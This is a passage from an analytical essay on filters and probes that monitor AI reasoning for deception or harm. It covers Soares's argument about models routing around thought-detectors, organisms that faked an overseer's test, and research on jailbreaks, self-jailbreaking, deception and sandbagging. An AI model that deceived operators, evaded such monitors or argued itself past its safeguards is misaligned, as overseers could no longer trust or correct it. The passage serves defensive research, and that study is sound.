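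Armstrong proposes having the system learn what the rules have in common. A cleaning robot breaks a white vase, so its owner forbids breaking white vases, and then it breaks a blue one. After a few such rules, the robot should infer that it mustn't break any vase. Detectors trained on labelled examples already generalise in roughly this way, so they should do better than a handwritten list. But the simplest rule that fits the examples may be the wrong one. As another reader pointed out, a system whose owners reward it by pressing a button may learn that the aim is to get the button pressed. The lie detectors that Hopkins and colleagues trained also generalised poorly to unfamiliar kinds of lie. Yudkowsky's explanation is that a short word can stand for a very complicated boundary. The molecules that "poisonous" covers have no simple description, and he expects the same of "harmful".

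### From blocked options to blocked thoughts

In *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023), Soares applies similar reasoning to thoughts. He imagines an AI whose training has left it with an internal mechanism that detects and shuts down the beginnings of deceptive thinking, which amounts to a cognitive firewall inside the model. He grants that real developers might be unable to find such thoughts, or might drive them out of sight, but he thinks there is a deeper obstacle. His argument goes roughly like this:

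1. Deceiving the operators would help the model reach a goal that it keeps pursuing.
2. The detector stops thoughts that it recognises as deceptive or as leading to deception. It changes neither the goal nor the fact that deception would help.
3. The model has general methods for solving problems. Each is useful and harmless alone, and the model can combine them in ways that never came up in training.
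4. Some combinations produce a plan that deceives the operators, although the detector recognises none of the thoughts along the way.
5. A detector broad enough to catch all these combinations would also stop much of the general problem-solving that makes the model useful.

A detector that leaves the model useful will let some deceptive plans through, and the risk grows as the model gets better at combining its methods.

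Soares illustrates this with an AI that sends instructions for experiments to a biology laboratory. Long instructions take longer to come back because people review them, but the AI can't think about the review, since its detector treats that as a step towards deception. It sees only an unexplained delay that might tie up the laboratory, so it looks for patterns in the delays. When its reasoning keeps stalling, it restates the problem in an abstract form that it also uses for strategy games and network routing. A search in that form produces a schedule for sending the instructions that happens to avoid careful review. The developers wanted the AI to do each of these things: check a plan for flaws, investigate a delay and restate a hard problem.

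Soares calls the story "fanciful and unlikely" and expects the thoughts of real systems to be stranger and much harder to read. He claims that any set of mental tools good enough for difficult work will have some weakness of this kind, though probably a different one. The story illustrates this claim but isn't evidence for it.

### How well the premises hold up

Whether deception would help depends on the task. A model translating a recipe gains nothing by misleading anyone, but an agent that needs human approval might finish sooner if it could use deception to avoid the wait. The argument also assumes that the AI keeps pursuing its goal after a thought is blocked. If the firewall ends the reply, as the Anthropic system described by Cunningham and colleagues does, the model cannot look for another route within that reply. Soares's detector removes only the thought, so the AI can continue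 working and try again. In his example, only the AI notices the stalls. A firewall run by an operator could count them, and 50 blocked thoughts during a single order of experiments would be a good reason to pause the job and have someone review it.

The second premise is true of any firewall, since a firewall leaves the model itself unchanged.

It is also hard to deny that developers are at least trying to build AI capable of flexible recombination. In *Truth and Advantage* (2023), a companion piece, Soares compares preventing this to keeping an AI from finding out that the Earth is round. Feeding it flat-Earth literature might work for a while. But an AI that has learned some trigonometry and knows about shadows in Alexandria and Syene, two ancient Egyptian cities, can work out the Earth's circumference, as Eratosthenes did. Soares argues that the belief may never go through a faint stage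 when a developer could catch it, because what comes before it is a growing skill with maps, shadows and triangles. This is a problem for a firewall, which needs an early sign of the forbidden thought.

The analogy shows only how an AI could discover that deception is useful. A harmful plan also requires the AI to act on that discovery. Soares thinks the discovery and the action are about equally hard to prevent, but admits that he offers little defence of this claim.

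The fourth premise holds only if the detector is tied to one way of representing a problem. Soares's detector recognises deception when the AI is thinking about laboratory staff, but it has never had to work on an abstract diagram of the same situation. People's inhibitions can fail in a similar way. Soares gives the example of Paul Tibbets, who dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima, although few people could bring themselves to kill even a hundred strangers by hand.

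The laboratory story is least convincing here, though. To draw the diagram, the AI must describe the operators and how carefully each checks its work. A detector that blocks thoughts about review should have fired at that point. The AI must also turn the answer back into a schedule, and a second model could read that schedule and check why the instructions go out when they do. So the premise is much stronger against a detector that matches familiar patterns than against one that works out what a plan would do. The better kind of detector needs to understand the plan nearly as well as the planner does, which becomes harder as the planner improves.

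When a model reasons in English, people can still read the reasoning it writes out, even if it restates the problem. In *But some AIs partly think in English*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares and Yudkowsky give the example of OpenAI's o1, which wrote that the best approach might be "to play dumb". Even a simple detector could find a thought stated that plainly.

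The last premise concerns how much useful reasoning a detector would block, and Soares gives no figures for it. If a detector blocked every search through an abstract diagram, the AI would lose its ability to play strategy games and plan routes. A narrower detector that blocked only searches that also include the people who supervise the model would interfere with scheduling and much ordinary office work, but not with protein design. Only measurement can settle how much useful reasoning a detector blocks for each deceptive plan it catches, and the amount will differ between a model that designs proteins and one that manages people.

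Soares's argument is therefore strongest when a capable agent pursues a goal for a long time, can keep trying after each block, and is monitored by a detector that recognizes only familiar forms of deception. It gives much less reason to distrust a filter on short conversations. Even in the strongest case, the argument shows that some deceptive plans could get through but gives no estimate of how many.

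### A more mundane detour

Mark Xu, of the Alignment Research Center, read a draft of *Deep Deceptiveness* and asked why the AI's nearest way around the block would be a translation into an abstract diagram "instead of something far more mundane". Soares called this a fine question and left it open.

In a mundane version, the AI might notice that short instructions come back quickly and start sending its experiments in small batches. A much less capable model could do this, since it takes no theory of why it works and no unusual abstraction. That makes the general worry more plausible, but also easier to study. Soares warns that good behaviour in a young system is little evidence of how it will behave later. But if simple detours appear first, developers will see some of them while the system is still weak and can find out what their detectors miss. However, small batches look exactly like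 sensible laboratory practice, and in most cases that is what they would be.

Xu also thought that Soares was arguing against the wrong approach, because most people who want honest AI would rather train it to report faithfully on what is happening inside it than simply penalise deception. Soares was less optimistic about the big AI companies, where he had met researchers who seemed to think that penalising deception would be enough. He also expected honest reporting to face a similar difficulty. An AI may understand its own reasoning well and still not care about reporting it, and shallow training in honesty may stop working as the AI becomes more capable.

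Xu's target still seems better. Operators who ask what a schedule is for need to know that it will reduce review, and a truthful answer would tell them this however the AI arrived at the schedule. Soares's AI couldn't give that answer, because its detector stops it from thinking about review at all. Blocking a thought can prevent the model from reporting it honestly, so a firewall that flags thoughts about oversight but lets the model finish them may leave operators better informed than one that deletes them.

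### Deception without deceptive thoughts

*Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception*, a later post that defends Soares's point, begins with an example from 2000, when the computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop his simulated organisms from replicating too fast. After each mutation, he paused the simulation, measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment, and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to stop replicating during the test and start again afterwards. When he made the test harder to recognise, they began speeding up at random, so some of them passed.

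These organisms had no thoughts, so a detector for deceptive thinking would have found nothing. The post concludes that deception was a property of the environment and its overseer more than of the organisms. Unlike the laboratory story, this happened, although the post retells it at third hand. It took many generations, during which Ofria's test removed the organisms it caught and the others multiplied. A deployed model faces similar pressure only if something keeps the approaches that succeed and drops those that fail. That could be further training or the model's own trial and error on a long task, which is the case the post discusses.

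Ofria solved this by tracking replication rates along each line of descent as the simulation ran and eliminating any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors. The post describes this as watching for the bad outcome and shutting it down, and expresses doubt that the same approach would be safe for AI, because operators might notice the danger too late. A commenter pointed out that Ofria had done something more thorough by building the limit into the ordinary environment. The organisms no longer had a more permissive world to return to after the test, so they had nothing to gain by faking.

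The post proposes giving the model good goals instead of steering it away from bad thoughts. A model that actively wanted not to deceive anyone would look for ways its plans might mislead people, including ways its developers had never thought of. To instill such goals, the post suggests that researchers find out how models represent their objectives and then train the models on how much people like those objectives, though it says this will probably be very difficult. One commenter doubted that even true oversight of a model's internals would be enough, because the model also has to interpret human feedback correctly.

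A reader of *Deep Deceptiveness* used the analogy of a firm whose staff believe that some rules must never be broken. Someone suggests running a blind search over possible procedures and hiring contractors to carry out whatever it recommends, so that nobody at the firm does anything wrong. A colleague objects that this is just a way around the rules. The staff are using their own intelligence to protect the rules, and an outside filter can't make a model do that. But if researchers could reliably give a model that attitude, they would have solved most of the problem they wanted a firewall for.

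### Soares's two ways out

Soares doesn't claim the problem is impossible to solve. One solution is to ensure that deception wouldn't serve any of the AI's aims. The AI could then think as hard as it liked about whether to deceive its operators, and the correct answer would be no. In *Truth and Advantage* he says ensuring this is as hard as solving alignment completely.

Partial versions are easier to build. In the laboratory story, the AI avoids review because review causes delays. If its measure of success ignored the time its instructions spent under review, it would lose this reason to do so. Ofria's fix worked in a similar way. An operator can remove such reasons one at a time, but an AI with a broad goal may have many, including some that nobody has thought of, so the problem of the nearest unblocked strategy returns.

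The other solution is to keep the AI from ever combining its thoughts in a way that leads it to notice and exploit the usefulness of deception. Soares thinks this would take a deep understanding of the AI's methods and how it combines them. He suggests that developers would probably have to approve the domains it thinks about. The AI would also alert its operators whenever a clever new combination sharply raised its predicted chance of success, and a large team of people who understand its psychology would review each combination.

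This kind of alert responds to a sudden improvement on any subject, so it doesn't require a definition of deception. It would also go off whenever the AI had a good idea. People could perhaps review every alert from a system that makes a few important discoveries a month, but a coding assistant with millions of users would produce far too many to review.

### Blocklists and allowlists

A blocklist permits everything it doesn't name, so it has to be extended as a system becomes more capable and can conceive of more plans. Arbital therefore recommends allowlists, which forbid everything they don't name.

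*Corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan* applies the idea to thinking. The text comes from a novel by Yudkowsky, as *Jan Kulveit's corrigibility thoughts distilled* explains, and describes how an imaginary civilisation would design a limited AI in an emergency. It lists principles for an AI that nobody in the novel has built. "Whitelisting" means defining every boundary by what is allowed. "Domaining" means that the AI learns only what its task requires and tries to think about separate subjects separately, because much of the danger comes from reasoning across them. For example, it shouldn't consult its model of its operators while it designs a machine part. "Behaviorism" goes further and forbids detailed models of other minds altogether.

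Keeping domains apart matters more than the allowlist itself. An allowlist that approves thoughts one at a time has the same weakness as a blocklist, since approved thoughts can still add up to a forbidden plan. Suppose developers approve 50 methods of reasoning, ten in each of five domains. The model can choose three of them in 19,600 ways, but in only 600 if all three must come from the same domain. A team could examine 600 combinations, though real reasoning has more than three steps and doesn't divide so neatly into domains.

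In Soares's laboratory example, a rule keeping domains separate would have stopped the AI when it began to study the habits of the people reading its instructions. But the rule would also have prevented the AI from working out that nobody reads instructions on a Sunday, or from explaining an unusual experiment in terms a tired technician could follow. Much inventive work applies a method from one field to another, so the rule would most limit a capable AI on the tasks where people most want its help.

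The two kinds of list make opposite mistakes when something unfamiliar comes up.

| | Blocklist | Allowlist |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar reasoning | Continues | Stops |
| Typical mistake | False negative | False positive |
| Continuing work for developers | A new rule for each new way round | A new permission for each new kind of task |
| Main cost | Harm that nobody foresaw | Useful work that nobody foresaw |

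An allowlist also requires a filter that can interpret the model's thoughts well enough to identify the permitted ones. It has to block anything the filter can't interpret, whereas a blocklist can let it through. Since researchers can read only part of what a model's activations contain, a strict allowlist for activations would block nearly everything. An allowlist is more practical for written reasoning, provided the model writes in terms its operators understand, which is another of the principles in Yudkowsky's novel.

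Developers can also limit an allowlist to the areas where the danger is greatest. Anthropic's revised biology rules for Fable 5 already do something like this for requests and outputs. Developers of an AI that orders experiments might let it reason freely about proteins but require approval for any reasoning about the people who check its work. That category is much narrower than "deception", and annotators could probably agree on it more often. However, the rule would miss an AI that sends small batches because they come back sooner.

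## Stopping written reasoning step by step

A filter on written reasoning, whether it works from a blocklist or an allowlist, has to judge each step before the model builds on it. The general procedure looks like this:

```
context = the user's request
interventions = 0

while the model is still reasoning:
    step  = the reasoning step the model proposes next
    score = how safe the step is, given the context

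    if score is high:
        ACCEPT    add the step to the context
    else if score is very low, or interventions has reached its limit:
        HALT      stop the reasoning and refuse
    else:
        REWRITE   add a safer version of the step to the context
        or
        REDIRECT  drop the step and add a corrective phrase
        interventions = interventions + 1

write the answer from the context
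```

The model continues from the text in its context, so a step the filter drops has no direct influence on the next one. Rewriting keeps the line of thought but changes its content, while redirecting discards the step and pushes the model to try something else. Some systems, such as REACT, edit the model's activations at this point instead of its text. Only halting prevents another attempt within the same reply, so Soares's argument about detours applies mainly to filters that rewrite or redirect.

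### The length of a step and the cost of a check

A step can be a sentence, a paragraph or a fixed number of tokens. Reasoning models usually leave a blank line between steps, which is a natural place to cut. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) cuts traces there, while *The Point of No Return* (Merrill and Srivastava, 2026) cuts them into sentences. The four models in the second paper wrote 43 to 70 sentences per trace on average, with about 9 to 15 words in each.

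Short steps give the detector little evidence. In the retailer example, "I'll take them at their word" could come from the defender's trace or the attacker's, so the detector has to reread the earlier steps every time. Long steps contain more evidence, but a single long paragraph might set out a whole harmful method before the detector checks it.

Short steps also mean more checks. Suppose each check takes a tenth of a second and the model waits for the result. Checking a 60-sentence trace after every sentence would add six seconds, while checking it after each of its 12 paragraphs would add 1.2 seconds, or somewhat more because each check covers more text.

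The detector can avoid most of this delay by working in parallel with the model. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Content Safety*, built a monitor that reads each step as it appears and interrupts the model when it finds a fault. They report negligible delay and say the best version located the faulty step about 87% of the time on a test of 450 traces. Their monitor looks for bad logic, endless loops and reasoning that an attacker has hijacked. They leave harmful content to other filters, but a parallel monitor could check for that too.

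The drawback is that the model keeps writing while the check runs. If a sentence takes 0.3 seconds to write and a check takes one second, the model will write about three more sentences before the interrupt arrives. This is harmless if the software can discard them, but not if the trace is appearing on the user's screen or the model has already sent an email. Visible traces can leak information even without this delay. *Chain of Risk* (2026) describes models that list methods or operational details in their reasoning and then refuse, so a filter that edits only the final answer leaves those details visible.

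### Scoring a step in three ways

Pan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SFCoT*, follow the general procedure closely. Their system gives each step three scores between 0 and 1, with 1 meaning fully safe:

- The lexical score comes from a list of sensitive words and text patterns.
- The semantic score comes from a small neural network that reads the step for its meaning, and is supposed to catch things like evasive phrasing.
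- The policy score depends on how the step fits into the rest of the reasoning, for example whether it helps to get round a rule over several steps.

The system combines them in a weighted sum:

*S* = 0.3 · *S*_lexical + 0.5 · *S*_semantic + 0.2 · *S*_policy

If the total falls in the safe band, the model continues. If it falls in the unsafe band, the system cuts off the reasoning and stops. In the grey band between them, the system writes several paraphrases of the step and scores each one. If the scores vary a lot, it rewrites the step. If several interventions fail, it issues a warning.

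Take the would-be attacker from the retailer example, who asked to do the same to another shop and then called it an authorised test. The model proposes the step "I'll take them at their word and look for one." Suppose the step scores 0.9 for its words, 0.6 for its meaning and 0.2 for its place in the reasoning. Suppose also that the grey band runs from 0.4 to 0.7. (All these figures are invented, and Pan and colleagues don't publish their thresholds.) The sum is

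0.3 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.27 + 0.30 + 0.04 = 0.61

so the step goes to the grey-zone check. The defender's trace contains nearly the same sentence. If it got the same lexical and semantic scores but 0.9 for policy, its total would be 0.75 and the model would carry on.

The policy score separates the two cases here, but it has the smallest weight and can move the total by at most 0.2. A step with perfect lexical and semantic scores therefore gets at least 0.8, however suspicious it looks in context. With these invented bands, the policy score could never flag such a step by itself. That is a problem for a cognitive firewall because context matters most when a harmful plan is made of innocent-looking steps.

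The grey-zone check also has an odd gap. Pan and colleagues reason that a safe statement should stay safe when reworded, so they treat widely varying scores as a sign of trouble. But a step that scores 0.61 in every wording would presumably pass, because its score doesn't vary.

### Redirecting the first few steps

*Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeThink, which works on models that reason about images as well as text. SafeThink scores the reasoning with an existing safety classifier, usually Llama Guard 3, on a scale from −1 to 1. If a proposed step takes the score below zero, SafeThink rejects the step, inserts "Wait, think safely" and has the model try again.

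Ghosal and colleagues tested rejecting the step and letting the model try again without the phrase. They used three models and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model past its safeguards. Even the safest of up to 20 alternatives for a step stayed below the safety threshold. With the phrase inserted, two alternatives were enough to reach it. The models could still produce safe reasoning, but the jailbreak had made it so improbable that sampling alone hardly ever produced it.

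To choose the phrase, the researchers used GPT-4 to generate corrections of up to five tokens for unsafe traces. They compared these on how often the next step was safe and how far the phrase shifted the model's normal predictions. Phrases that mentioned safety worked much better than "Wait, think again", which had little effect, so the phrase apparently needed to specify what to reconsider.

Ghosal and colleagues also tested how long the filter has to stay on by switching it off after the first few steps of a trace. The rate of harmful output fell steeply and levelled off within three steps, often within two. They think that a jailbroken model settles on a harmful plan early and spends the rest of the trace elaborating it, so correcting the early steps changes the later ones too.

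### Choosing the moment by attention

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Guard*, present ReasoningGuard, a system that inserts a safety reminder into every reasoning trace without scoring the reasoning for harm. They focus on where to put the reminder.

When a model processes a token, it gives different weights to the earlier tokens, which researchers call attention. Some tokens receive far more attention from later ones than their meaning would explain. Wang and colleagues found that in reasoning traces, such a token tends to mark the point where the model finishes restating the request and begins to work on it. ReasoningGuard searches at most the first 25 tokens of the reasoning for the one that receives the most attention from the tokens that follow, and inserts the reminder right after it. The reminder starts with "Wait", includes an instruction to be responsible and ends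 with "should I even be answering this?" The system then samples several continuations, ten by default, and keeps the one that gives the most attention to the reminder.

The table shows how an 8-billion-parameter model from the DeepSeek-R1 series performed with the reminder in different places. The harmful requests come from the AdvBench collection. XSTest checks for over-refusal with harmless questions that sound dangerous, and higher scores are better.

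| Position of the reminder | Harmful reasoning | Harmful answers | XSTest (two scores) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very start of the reasoning | 4% | 8% | 0.37 and 0.56 |
| After the first sentence | 30% | 16% | 0.95 and 0.84 |
| After the attention peak | 6% | 4% | 0.89 and 0.81 |

A reminder at the start prevented most harm but made the model refuse far too often, perhaps because its reasoning hadn't yet established what the user wanted. A reminder one sentence later was much less effective. A reminder at the attention peak gave nearly the best result for both harm and excessive refusals, although the AdvBench figures seem to rest on only 50 requests, so the difference between 4% and 6% would be a single request.

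ReasoningGuard does not define a dangerous thought or set a threshold for one. It is more like a well-timed instruction than a firewall, but its results are useful for anyone building a firewall that redirects a model's reasoning.

### Results on harmful requests and ordinary tasks

Pan and colleagues, Ghosal and colleagues and Wang and colleagues used different models and tests, so their figures don't rank the systems.

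| | SFCoT | SafeThink | ReasoningGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Qwen3-8B | Six open image-and-text models | Five open text models, 7 to 32 billion parameters |
| Harmful requests | 195 jailbreaks from JailBreakV-28K | JailbreakV-28K, Hades, FigStep and MM-SafetyBench | AdvBench and SorryBench, with and without jailbreaks |
| Harmful output before and after | 58.97% to 12.31% | 44.01% to 5.30% on average | Answers to plain AdvBench requests: from 12–54% to 0–2% |
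| Ordinary tasks before and after | MMLU (exam questions): 76.9% to 69.8%. GSM8K (school maths): 89.8% to 82.7%. MBPP (short programs): 69.8% to 63.3% | MathVista (maths with pictures): 63.51% to 63.46% | Average over MMLU, GPQA and MATH-500 for two of the models: 71.3% to 70.3% |
| Added time | Not reported | 0.1 to 0.6 seconds per query | 7% to 9% |

SFCoT let through 24 of the 195 jailbreaks, compared with 115 for the unprotected model and 88 for a filter on the final output. When Pan and colleagues removed the grey-zone check, 36 got through. Rewriting doubtful steps improved usefulness much more than safety. When they truncated those steps instead, 27 jailbreaks got through, but the quality of the replies, which another model rated from 1 to 5, fell from 4.6 to 2.1.

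Pan and colleagues report that their system affects ordinary tasks only slightly, because the model kept about 91% of its scores. But on school maths, its error rate rose from about 10% to 17%. They suggest that some test questions carry safety risks, which the system filtered or rewrote. This is hard to believe of school maths. The system probably interfered with a good deal of harmless arithmetic, but the paper doesn't report how many harmless steps the system flagged, which would settle the matter.

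SafeThink's results look better, even though the researchers sampled three responses to each jailbreak and recorded a failure if any of them contained harm in the reasoning or the answer. The system added little time because it usually intervened only briefly. However, the researchers selected its phrase using 500 examples from the same four collections that they used for testing. MathVista also contains few questions that a safety classifier would flag, so we can learn little from the result about how the system would treat a doctor who asks about poisons. Even on MathVista, when the researchers raised the threshold from 0 to 0.3, two of the models lost about four points of accuracy, while safety hardly improved.

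ReasoningGuard caused a larger than average loss on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The 8-billion-parameter model fell from 52% to 43% and a 7-billion-parameter model from 62% to 50%, while the 32-billion-parameter model in the same series improved slightly. ReasoningGuard was also less effective against some attacks. Under one automated method of writing jailbreaks, half of QwQ-32B's answers were still harmful, down from 74%.

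On SorryBench, the 8-billion-parameter model with ReasoningGuard complied with harmful requests in 2% of its reasoning traces but in 16% of its final answers. Some answers were harmful even though the judge had found nothing wrong with the reasoning, so a system using a firewall that cleaned up every trace would still need to check the output as well.

### A model that argues itself out of refusing

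None of these three systems checks for one named pattern of reasoning. A good first target would be "self-jailbreak", which Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) identified in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*. In a self-jailbreak, a model recognises that a request is harmful and then argues itself out of that judgment. In one example, a model recognised that a question about bomb-making was harmful, supposed that the user might be a student, and answered.

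Mao and colleagues divided each trace into three stages: noticing a risk, analysing it, and deciding how to respond. They ran 2,000 prompts from a jailbreak collection, had Llama Guard judge the answers, and used another model to check whether the reasoning had identified the risk. Nearly 80% of the unsafe answers they analysed followed a self-jailbreak, in which the model recognised the harm but answered anyway. For DeepSeek-R1 the figure was 93.7%. In the rest, the model had never recognised the harm.

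The models talked themselves round in three ways:

- Between 57% and 59% of self-jailbreaks relied on a warning, as if adding a disclaimer made the answer acceptable.
- In 37% to 41%, the model reinterpreted a malicious request as a benign one, for example as educational.
- In 2% to 5%, it got tangled up in complicated or contradictory conditions in the prompt and drew a faulty conclusion.

This pattern is useful for a firewall because its two parts come in a fixed order. The filter could record when a step identifies harm, then check later steps for a decision to help anyway. In the retailer example, this would separate the attacker's trace from the defender's, because only the attacker's trace contains an earlier note that the user wants to rob another shop.

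A rule like this would also interrupt some justified changes of mind. A question about how to kill a process on a computer may set off a brief alarm that the model is right to dismiss. Chacón Menke and colleagues found the activation pattern for a harmful prompt at the start of reasoning about safe prompts too, so such alarms may be common. The shares that Mao and colleagues report come only from unsafe answers, so they can't show how often a model is right to override its first judgment. A better rule would allow the change of mind only if something in the conversation justifies it, such as evidence that the user owns the servers. This would exclude invented excuses ("the user might be a student"), but the detector would have to judge evidence as well as spot a sequence.

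The trace may also leave out the first part of the pattern. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes one trace in which a model openly planned a cover story for information it was hiding, and another in which it presented the concealment as offering "a different perspective". A filter triggered when the model admits a problem would catch only the first.

Mao and colleagues' own remedy is training rather than a firewall. They take traces with self-jailbreaks and either rewrite the faulty analysis or add a self-check at the end, then fine-tune the model on the corrected versions. With rewriting, Qwen3-32B's average harmful rate across five safety tests fell from 39.8% to 6.1%, and its average on maths, science and coding tests fell by less than one point. A filter could make the same kind of correction while the model is running, but Mao and colleagues didn't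 test this.

*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) trains the model to decide whether a request is safe before it starts reasoning, on the grounds that reasoning weakens its safeguards. This should help models that decide too late. But the self-jailbreak results suggest that many models already judge correctly at the beginning, and an early decision helps little if the model can reconsider it while reasoning.

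### When a model commits itself to deceiving

Evidence suggests that a firewall against deception can't ignore the later steps of a trace, although SafeThink worked by acting in the first three. Merrill and Srivastava looked for the point where a model becomes much more likely to deceive. They built five situations where a model could gain by deceiving, including a card game with bluffing, a used-car sale and a financial adviser who earns commission. They never told the models to deceive. The rules of each situation determined whether the outcome counted as deceptive, so nobody had to guess from a transcript.

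To find the turning point, they kept the first *k* sentences of a trace fixed and had the model write 50 new endings. The share of endings that were deceptive gave the deception rate after sentence *k*:

*p*(*k*) = deceptive endings after sentence *k* / 50

They then measured how much each sentence changed it:

Δ(*k*) = *p*(*k*) − *p*(*k* − 1)

If 10 of the 50 endings are deceptive before a sentence and 30 are deceptive after it, the rate has jumped from 0.2 to 0.6. Merrill and Srivastava counted any jump above 0.3 as a point of commitment. Because testing each sentence takes 50 endings, they searched for the sharpest changes instead of testing them all.

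On average, the first such jump came 57% to 67% of the way through the trace, depending on the model, or around the 25th to the 43rd sentence in traces of 43 to 70 sentences. A filter that switched off after three short steps would have stopped checking long before then. The difference makes sense, because a jailbreak supplies the harmful aim at the outset, while a model selling a car can reason for a long time before deciding whether to mention the brakes.

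A jump of this size appeared in at most 58% of any tested model's deceptive traces, and in only 16% of GPT-OSS-20B's. In the rest, the chance of deception may have risen gradually or been high from the start, so a firewall can't rely on finding a single decisive sentence.

Traces also turned sharply towards honesty. In GPT-OSS-20B, 71% of the honest traces contained a sentence that cut the probability of deception by more than 0.3. That sentence came about halfway through on average, and until then deception was a real possibility. A firewall that halted the reasoning at the first sign of deception would stop many of these traces before they turned honest.

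Merrill and Srivastava also tried to detect the jumps automatically by training classifiers on four of the situations and testing them on the fifth. Classifiers that used only the frequencies of words and word pairs did about as well as guessing, with an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.54. Those that used the model's attention and activations reached 0.70 to 0.76, which is still far too inaccurate to justify halting a model.

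People could still often see the decision in the text, even though the vocabulary of the deciding sentence differed from one situation to the next. When the researchers showed people the reasoning up to the point of commitment, most found the outcome unclear, and the majority verdict was "deceptive" for only 26% of the examples. That share rose to 79% when they included the sentence that caused the jump. A language model that reads for meaning might also recognize the decision, but Merrill and Srivastava didn't test one as a detector.

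The test situations are simple, and the labels are based on the model's actions, so they don't establish intent. In a maze game, for example, a guide is labeled deceptive whenever it recommends a move that isn't on a shortest route, even if the move was an honest mistake. The sampling method is far too slow for live use, but developers could use it to label partial traces with their risk of deception and then train a detector on them.

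### What happens after the filter steps in

A changed step is useful only if the model reasons well afterwards. Von Recum and colleagues tested this on maths, science and logic problems, with no harmful requests. They selected problems that nine open reasoning models had all solved, including 600 in maths. Then they altered the models' own reasoning at five points between 10% and 90% of the way through, and had each model write eight continuations.

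Some of the alterations were harmless, such as a paraphrase or a correct step written by another model. Others inserted random characters, a passage from Wikipedia or something misleading, such as a false mathematical fact. In most cases, the models still reached the right answer. The smallest model had the most trouble, and early alterations did more damage than late ones. After an unrelated Wikipedia passage about slavery, one model wrote "Wait, hold on", noted that its problem was about a two-digit number and went back to it.

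Such expressions of doubt seem to be important for recovery. They became much more frequent right after an alteration and returned to normal within about five sentences. When the researchers added "Wait" after the altered step, the models recovered more often. The largest gain, about 20 percentage points, came when the alteration was the beginning of an unrelated chain of thought, inserted early in the trace. SafeThink and ReasoningGuard also begin their corrections with "Wait", though SafeThink's failed phrases suggest that doubt alone doesn't lead a jailbroken model back to safety.

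Paraphrasing caused the most consistent loss of accuracy, although it was meant to leave the content unchanged. The paraphrases removed much of the doubt in the original reasoning, and the models continued in the same confident style. When the researchers paraphrased the first tenth of the reasoning, several models wrote traces about 60% shorter. Something similar might explain part of SFCoT's losses on ordinary tasks, since it also replaces the model's words. The comparison is loose because von Recum and colleagues paraphrased everything up to the chosen point, while SFCoT rewrites single steps. Still, a system that rewrites reasoning should probably keep the model's expressions of doubt.

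Recovery also made the reasoning longer. Averaged over the models, its length more than tripled after an inserted Wikipedia passage and grew by about 40% to 70% after a wrong step. A firewall that interferes with harmless reasoning may therefore leave the answer correct but make the user wait much longer for it, and accuracy scores don't measure that delay.

Because of this ability to recover, a firewall's false positive on a maths problem usually won't ruin the answer. But a model that can return to a sum after someone inserts nonsense might also return to a harmful plan after a filter removes one step. Von Recum and colleagues' problems can't show whether it would. SafeThink's tests are more encouraging, because jailbroken models mostly stayed safe after an early correction, but those models were answering single requests and had no lasting goal to return to. Until someone tests agents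 on long tasks, a firewall that redirects a model should keep checking after each intervention and halt the model if it returns to the same idea. Even then, the firewall protects only against plans that depend on what the model writes down.

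## Detecting and changing dangerous reasoning in activations

A model's activations contain some information that doesn't appear in its output, so a filter that reads them might catch plans that a text filter would miss. It could also act sooner, because the activations for one token exist before the model chooses the next. But it has to turn thousands of numbers into a decision, usually with a linear probe.

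### Building a linear probe

Suppose a model had only three activations, and that for the current token they are 0.5, −1 and 2. A probe has one learned weight for each of them, say 2, 1 and 0.5, and a constant, say −0.5. (All these figures are invented.) The score is the weighted sum of the activations plus the constant:

*z* = 2 × 0.5 + 1 × (−1) + 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 = 0.5

A standard formula converts this score into a probability between 0 and 1:

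*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, so a threshold of 0 means "more likely than not". A score of 0.5 gives a probability of 0.62, a score of 2 gives 0.88, and a score of −2 gives 0.12.

To train the probe, the computer runs it on labelled examples and calculates a loss for each, which is −ln *p* if the example is harmful and −ln(1 − *p*) if it is harmless. A harmful example with a score of 3 has a loss of 0.05, while one with a score of −3 has a loss of 3.05, so confident mistakes produce by far the largest losses. The computer then adjusts the probe's weights slightly to reduce the loss and repeats this many times, leaving the model unchanged.

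A probe's weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and its score measures how far the current activations lie along that direction. The probe can therefore separate harmful examples from harmless ones only as well as a flat boundary can.

The probability also depends on the mix of examples in training. If half the training examples were harmful but only one real case in 100 is, an output of 62% from a probe well calibrated on the training mix corresponds to a probability of less than 2% in practice. Developers usually treat the output as a score and choose a threshold by experiment.

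### Training on whole exchanges

Cunningham and colleagues trained a probe that must make a prediction at every token, but each of its labels covers a whole exchange of request and reply. The label is 1 if the exchange contains harmful content that the model should have refused to produce, and 0 otherwise. The data doesn't mark where the harm begins, and much of the training method is designed to handle this.

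The probe reads the activations from all the model's layers, joined into one long list. During training, the software averages the scores over the latest 16 tokens before it converts them into a probability. Four tokens are enough to show the effect:

| Scores | Average | Fires at a threshold of zero? |
|---|---|---|
| −2, −2, 5, −2 | −0.25 | No |
| 1, 2, 2, 3 | 2 | Yes |

In the first row, one word triggered the probe. Its score of 5 means a probability above 99%, so a filter without averaging would have ended the reply there. In the second row, no single score is as high, but all of them are positive. Averaging delays detection. If the scores jumped from −2 to 2 and stayed there, a 16-token average would rise above zero only at the ninth token after the jump.

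With an ordinary loss, an opening shared by harmful and harmless exchanges would get a score in between, like the shared opening in the retailer example. Cunningham and colleagues instead give each token a weight in the loss that depends on its averaged score *z̄*:

*w*ₜ = e^(*z̄*ₜ/τ) / (sum of e^(*z̄*/τ) over all tokens)

This is called a softmax. The setting τ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the highest scores. If τ is close to zero, only the highest score matters, and if it is very large, all tokens count equally. They used τ = 1.

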